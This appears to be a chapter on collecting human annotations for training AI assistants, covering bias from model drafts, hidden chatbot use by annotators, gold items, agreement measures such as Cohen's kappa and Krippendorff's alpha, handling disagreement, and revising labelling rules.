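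The last two rows show the other problem. A model that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 81% of the time, because people copied some of its errors into the answer key. Unassisted labels have the opposite fault, since some of the annotators' own mistakes are counted as the model's, but at least those mistakes aren't biased in the model's favour.

Schroeder and colleagues found a similar rise with real annotators. GPT-4's F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

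Researchers can easily build this problem into a project. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the model and each other 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels, but went back to showing them for the remaining 160 texts. The annotators' agreement with the model on those texts may be partly due to seeing its labels.

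### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

An annotator who is supposed to write from scratch may start from a chatbot's draft instead, which introduces all these effects without the developer's knowledge. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained for this task, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and chatbots are particularly good at summarising.

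Later estimates were similar. In a larger study, Veselovsky and colleagues put the figure at about 30% for summaries. When Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on Prolific, an online research platform, 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. Neither figure describes today's professional annotators, who may be more careful because they could lose their jobs, but who also have better chatbots. Software can now also complete whole tasks unaided. In 2025 Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built to answer surveys passed 99.8% of attention checks, so passing such a check no longer proves that a person did the work.

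Software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Detectors have changed since then, but a vendor with annotators in many countries should test for this bias before accusing anyone of using AI.

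Even an accurate detector of AI-written text can produce many false accusations. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If annotators used chatbots for 300 of 1,000 answers, it would flag 240 of those and 35 human-written answers, so about one flag in eight would be wrong. If they used chatbots for only 50, it would flag 40 of those and about 48 human-written answers, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. Such a detector is of little use in a project that supplies model drafts, because the text annotators are allowed to use is already AI-written.

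Records of typing and pasting provide another kind of evidence, but they can mislead, because annotators can retype a chatbot's answer or paste from their own notes. Collecting these records also requires the kind of monitoring that led to complaints against Outlier. When annotators compare responses, they produce no text to examine unless they also have to justify their choice.

In Veselovsky and colleagues' larger study, asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by only about half. Workers who were asked not to use a model also wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want the best answer or an independent one. If they need independence, they should explain why, allow enough time, and ask about chatbot use without punishing honest replies.

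### Judging before seeing the draft

Annotators can commit to a judgement before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* used this order for its labels but didn't test whether it made a difference. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides better evidence. In a study of 199 people, it tested several ways of making them think before accepting an AI's advice about healthier meals, including having them decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's explanations did, but didn't eliminate it, and people disliked the most effective designs most.

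People who make their own judgement first can still change it for the worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both of these groups reported more influence from AI than the other students did, so their reports couldn't be used to tell whether the influence was good. But the developer has both judgements and can check the cases where they differ.

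Writing a full answer before opening the draft would use up the time that drafts save, so a compromise is for editors to spend two minutes listing what the answer must contain. For the smoke alarm, someone might write "battery, age of alarm, don't leave it disconnected", and then notice that the draft doesn't mention the alarm's age. With the good drafts in the earlier timing example, this would raise the average time from 19 minutes to 21, still well below the 30 needed to write from scratch. Any gain in quality is untested.

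### Using drafts from several models

Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing alternatives instead of a single set of suggestions, but didn't test this. Giving different annotators drafts from different models should at least stop one model's tendencies from dominating the data.

Using drafts from several models may not restore as much variety as people would provide, because models resemble each other. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels scored 0.62 with GPT-4's as the answer key, higher than either model scored against unassisted people. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. For prompts where variety matters, such as requests for poems or stories, a developer should keep buying some answers that people write from scratch.

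### Planting errors

A developer can insert known errors into some drafts and count how many each editor corrects. This is useful because editors may become less watchful as models improve and errors become rarer. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for hidden tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

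Planting a few errors won't necessarily make editors more careful. Beck and colleagues showed some annotators three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, and both groups did about equally well on the next seven. The annotators got no feedback, so telling editors promptly what they missed might work better.

The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones, and should include omissions. An editor who catches every changed digit may still miss most errors of reasoning. Before training on the answers, the developer must remove any planted errors that editors missed.

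### Keeping an unassisted control sample

The most informative safeguard is to have some people do the same work without drafts. Schroeder and colleagues could measure the shift in labels only because they had such a group. The 2019 study suggests that this group should be made up of different people, since suggestions can keep influencing people after they are removed.

If annotators write one answer in ten from scratch, the developer can compare those answers with the edited drafts for errors, omissions and variety throughout the project, not only in a pilot. In the cost example, this raises the average time from 19 minutes to 20.1. If the labels will be used to evaluate a model, the people who make them should not see that model's suggestions.

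### Paying for careful acceptance

Paying a fixed amount per draft rewards people for pressing "accept". Hourly pay avoids this, but none of these experiments compared the two.

The evidence that bonuses help is weak. Beck and colleagues paid annotators £1.95 and offered half of them an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but accuracy didn't improve. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Annotators with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so this doesn't show that making annotators more sceptical would help.

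A developer can also make accepting a draft as much work as correcting one. For example, it could require annotators to give a source for the draft's most important claim, whether or not they change it. An annotator who accepts the draft about the smoke alarm would then have to open the manufacturer's instructions, and might find the page about replacing old alarms.

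## Checking quality and revising the instructions

An annotator who passed the screening test can still misread a rule or become careless months later, and even good annotators disagree about some answers. Developers therefore need to check labels for as long as they buy them, and to work out whether each problem they find comes from the annotator or the instructions.

### Checks during production

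A project needs several checks, because each one misses something.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Confusing rules and unrealistic time limits | Rare cases, and carelessness that sets in later |
| Gold items | Guessing and misread rules | Poor judgement on questions with no fixed answer |
| Giving some tasks to several people | Unclear tasks, and annotators who differ from the rest | Mistakes that everyone makes |
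| Review by a more experienced person | Poor writing and ignored instructions | Errors that the reviewer also overlooks |
| Feedback to annotators | Misunderstandings that would otherwise recur | Rules that the reviewer has misunderstood too |
| Removing unreliable work | Damage from a few bad annotators | Wrong labels that look normal |

Gold items work only if annotators can't tell them from ordinary tasks. Suppose an annotator makes 200 two-way comparisons a week. Ten are gold items, and the annotator must get eight right to pass. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. Over four weeks, with 40 gold items and a pass mark of 30, both chances fall below 0.2%. One failed week is therefore a reason to talk to an annotator rather than dismiss them.

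Gold items that are too easy catch only annotators who guess. Bai and colleagues found that their annotators often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, although they could have checked the links with one click. A developer could test for this with a gold pair in which the more impressive answer cites a dead link.

Gold items are better for checking annotators' choices than their writing. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long project at IBM in which annotators wrote questions for an AI assistant, checked the passages it retrieved and corrected its answers. The researchers considered gold items unsuitable because a good conversation can take many forms. Developers can still test the correction step by planting errors in drafts.

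IBM instead reviewed conversations in stages. A vendor's quality team rejected 309 of the 800 conversations that its annotators had written for the main task. Software then flagged possible faults in the rest, such as too few corrections, and IBM's annotators reviewed about half of those conversations by hand. They accepted only 69% of the ones they reviewed, although the vendor had approved them all. They accepted 87% of the conversations written by IBM's team, but the comparison isn't neutral because they were judging their own group's work.

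In the extra tier, IBM's annotators took 30 to 45 minutes to review a conversation, about as long as the vendor's annotators took to create one.

Giving a random tenth of tasks to a second person adds only about 10% to the labelling bill. The choice has to be random, because a sample of difficult tasks would make the whole dataset look less consistent than it is.

When a developer removes an annotator, it has to decide what to do with the labels that person has already delivered. If the annotator began failing gold items in March, someone should recheck a sample of their labels from February before trusting the earlier work. This requires a record of who made each label and when.

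### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It includes matches that are due to luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of choices between A and B, and each picks A half the time. By chance alone they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved, which here is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

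Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each mark 90% of answers as safe, they will agree by chance on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Raw agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, slightly lower than in the first example.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha can handle larger teams, ordered scales and missing ratings:

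alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

One way to measure disagreement on a scale from 1 to 5 is to square the gap between two ratings, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 1 against 2. If the average squared gap is 0.8 between ratings of the same answer and 2 between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset, alpha is 1 − 0.8/2, or 0.6. The calculation uses whatever pairs of ratings exist for each answer, so no annotator has to rate every answer. A negative alpha means annotators disagree more than they would by chance.

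### Why the published figures aren't comparable

The last column of this table converts raw agreement into kappa, assuming two-way choices and 50% agreement by chance.

| Project | Who is compared | Published figure | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators who made the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who made none of it | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Researchers and annotators | About 63% | 0.26 |
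| HelpSteer2-Preference | The three closest judgements on each task | Weighted kappa of 0.878 | – |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest judgements on each task | Weighted kappa of 0.890 | – |

Even after conversion, the figures measure different things. Weighted kappa uses a different scale, and some pairs of answers are easier to compare than others. Wang and colleagues paired answers from 17 models ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner, whereas Anthropic's pairs came mostly from versions of one 52-billion-parameter model.

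Selecting the three closest judgements affects agreement most. If five people choose between A and B, at least three of them must agree, so the three closest judgements would match on every task even if all five people were guessing. HelpSteer's annotators had six options, so their three closest judgements could still differ, but the selection raises agreement in the same way.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured a similar effect. They had 33 students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with two students labelling each pair. The weighted kappa for judgements of which answer was better, and by how much, was 0.43, and it rose to 0.72 when they dropped the roughly 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. Removing disagreements will always raise agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are right, so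 the higher kappa does not by itself support their description of the filtered data as high quality.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Dsouza and Kovatchev also had the same students rate each answer separately from 1 to 5. The weighted kappa for these ratings was 0.48, so comparing answers was no more consistent than rating them. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. The researchers concluded that few pairs are ambiguous in themselves, and that the format and the choice of annotators matter more.

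The data also suggest that the students were unsure of their own opinions. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by that student's ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as it matched another student's direct choice (59%). The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have made the students less consistent.

A developer therefore can't assume that two different labels represent two firm opinions. The disagreement may have any of four causes.

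| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator fails gold items or can't explain the label | Give feedback and enough time, then remove the annotator if nothing improves |
| Missing expertise | Annotators change their minds when they see a reliable source | Supply sources or send the task to a specialist |
| Unclear instructions | Annotators explain the same rule differently | Rewrite the rule and add examples |
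| Different values | Annotators accept the same facts and the same reading of the rule, but still differ | Decide on a policy, or let the assistant answer different users differently |

The following procedure can separate them:

1. Pick about 100 items at random from those with strong disagreement.
2. A few weeks later, give them to the same annotators again without showing the earlier labels. If someone changes a label, check their gold items. Poor results suggest carelessness, while good ones suggest that the two answers are nearly equal.
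3. Ask those who repeat their label which rule they applied and what they think it means.
4. Show both sides the same evidence about any disputed fact, or ask a specialist.
5. Reword any rule that people read differently, and try it on new annotators.
6. Treat the disagreements that remain as differences of values, and check whether they follow country, age or some other characteristic.

Values come last because someone who has misread a rule can sound as if they are defending a principle.

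Attention checks alone can't identify the cause of low agreement. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions. In the study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers. Despite attention checks, agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, probably measured with Krippendorff's alpha. OpenAI's o3 agreed better with the workers' average, at 0.58.

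The researchers inspected cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suspected that the workers knew too little or had spent too little time. But o3 was grading by the researchers' own criteria, so the researchers may have sided with it partly because they interpreted those criteria the same way.

### Whether to discard minority judgements

Wang and colleagues filtered out outliers, then discarded tasks on which annotators still disagreed, reasoning that these tasks were too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference. Both methods make the data more consistent, which is sensible when one answer is correct and the dissenting annotator has made a mistake.

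Other researchers object that filtering can erase legitimate views. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), who argue that combining everyone's preferences favours the majority and ignores minorities. They also cite Leonardelli and colleagues (2021), who consider disagreement intrinsic to judging offensive language and oppose forcing annotators to agree.

Suppose a user shares a short story and asks whether it is any good. Three of five annotators prefer a gentle reply and two prefer a blunt one. If the developer trains on all five judgements, the reward model learns that the gentle reply wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer keeps only the three majority judgements, the gentle reply wins every time, and training keeps pushing the scores further apart, as if all five annotators had agreed.

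Collecting more ratings may not settle such cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined both students' labels from both formats, giving four per pair. On the most disputed pairs, alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which is still no better than chance.

Developers can also model the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that Poddar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to distinguish users with different preferences, and that these models outperformed existing approaches by 10% to 25%. A developer can try this only if it has kept the individual ratings.

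The best reason to discard a judgement is that someone has found a fault in it, such as a false claim or a misread rule. A reviewer should therefore read at least a sample of what a filter removes, and the developer should keep the discarded judgements and record why each was discarded.

### Learning from annotators' questions and mistakes

The pilot for IBM's project showed that the instructions hadn't made clear how difficult the conversations should be. Annotators wrote questions that the assistant could answer too easily. The vendor's annotators corrected an average of only 1.1 answers in a conversation of four turns, and IBM's own annotators corrected 1.5 in conversations averaging 3.7 turns.

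Rosenthal and colleagues rewrote the training slides, added examples of improved conversations, and built hints and a final checklist into the tool. In the main phase, the vendor's annotators corrected an average of 3.0 answers in 4.2 turns, and IBM's corrected 7.0 in 7.6. Some of the vendor's improvement came from leaving out conversations that its quality team had rejected.

IBM's seven annotators could message the researchers and join video calls. The vendor's 40 annotators had to send questions through a representative, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass on the answers. IBM's annotators produced longer conversations that drew on more than twice as many different passages. The researchers credit the closer contact, but they also paid IBM's annotators by the hour and the vendor's by the accepted conversation, and IBM's group was generally more experienced, so the study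 can't isolate the effect of closer contact.

Feedback from a few annotators can improve the instructions for many others. The researchers never received comments on the training materials from the vendor's annotators, but they found the same problems in the vendor's early work that IBM's annotators had already reported. They used the IBM annotators' reports to improve the guidelines and videos for the vendor.

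Practice didn't correct every misunderstanding. Ten of the vendor's annotators said they had created more than 100 conversations, and three of them still described the steps in the wrong order. A developer that uses a vendor should therefore keep direct contact with at least a few annotators.

### Finding unclear rules where models disagree

Models can also help find unclear rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts wrote rules for labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons, with 29 possible labels. The researchers had six models from different companies apply an early version of the rules to 6,595 statements by tutors. They measured disagreement on each statement by entropy, as Li and colleagues did in *CoAnnotating*, but rescaled the entropy so that six identical labels score 0 and six different ones score 1. If three models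 choose one label, two choose another and one chooses a third, the statement scores 0.56.

The researchers tried three ways of using the experts' time on the disputed statements. In each case a model wrote the revised rules, and the six models then applied them to 4,032 new statements that the experts had labelled.

| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy with the resulting rules |
|---|---|---|
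| Nothing further (early rules) | – | 53.4% |
| Reviewed changes proposed by a model | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelled disputed statements and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised the rules themselves over six months | About 300 hours, including all the labelling | 57.8% |

Reviewing a model's changes to the instructions achieved almost nothing. The model could detect that a rule was unclear, but could not determine how the experts wanted to resolve it. The experts supplied those decisions by labelling 60 disputed statements each.

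The experts had already finished the six-month project and were drawing on what they had learned from it, so the three hours weren't a substitute for those six months. He and colleagues tested the rules only on models, and human annotators might find different wording clearer. Experts should also label some randomly chosen statements, in case all six models misread a rule in the same way.

### Revising one rule

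Suppose the instructions for home-repair questions include the rule "Prefer answers that recommend a professional when a job is dangerous," and annotators have used it to compare 2,000 pairs of answers. When two annotators judged the same pair, they agreed only 64% of the time.

One disputed pair is about replacing a light switch. Answer A explains how to do it, starting with switching off the power and testing that it is off. Answer B tells the user to call an electrician. The annotators have good results on gold items and repeat their choices when they see the pair again. When the developer asks for their reasons, some say that all electrical work is dangerous, while others say that this job is safe with the power off. An annotator in Australia adds that only licensed electricians may do it there. The rule is unclear, and most of the annotators also didn't know about the licensing requirement.

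He and colleagues' experts defined each label with an explanation, clear examples, and borderline cases on both sides. The developer can use the same format:

- **Rule:** Prefer an answer that sends the user to a professional if the law requires one, or if a mistake could kill someone even when the user follows the safety steps. Otherwise, prefer full instructions that include those steps. If the law varies and the user hasn't named a country, the answer should say so.
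- **Clear case for a professional:** moving a gas pipe.
- **Borderline case for a professional:** replacing a light switch where the law requires an electrician.
- **Borderline case for instructions:** replacing a light switch where the law allows it.
- **Clear case for instructions:** changing the battery in a smoke alarm.

New annotators then apply the revised rule to 100 new pairs and agree 81% of the time. This is encouraging, but annotators can agree on the wrong labels. They would agree even more often if the rule were "always choose the shorter answer", so someone who knows what the developer wants must also check the labels.

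The developer also has to decide whether to redo the 2,000 old labels. It can take random samples of the old pairs and have some annotators relabel them under the old rule and others under the new one. The results might look like this:

| Type of repair | Old pairs | Labels that change under the old rule | Labels that change under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | 400 | 14% | 38% |
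| Everything else | 1,600 | 11% | 12% |

Some labels change even under the old rule, because annotators aren't perfectly consistent. The new rule raises the share of labels that change by 24 percentage points for electricity and gas but by only one for other repairs, so the developer should relabel the 400 electricity and gas pairs and keep the other labels. At five minutes per pair, this takes about 33 hours, compared with 167 for all the pairs. The developer should also record which version of the instructions the annotator used for each label.

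Labels used for testing need more care, because changing the rules can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. The developer should redo every affected test label and rescore older models before comparing them with new ones. The experts in He and colleagues' study returned to cases they had been unable to settle, but didn't reopen labels they had already agreed on. Some of the 4,032 test labels may therefore follow earlier versions of the rules. If so, the experts' final version would have lost points where it conflicted with those outdated labels.
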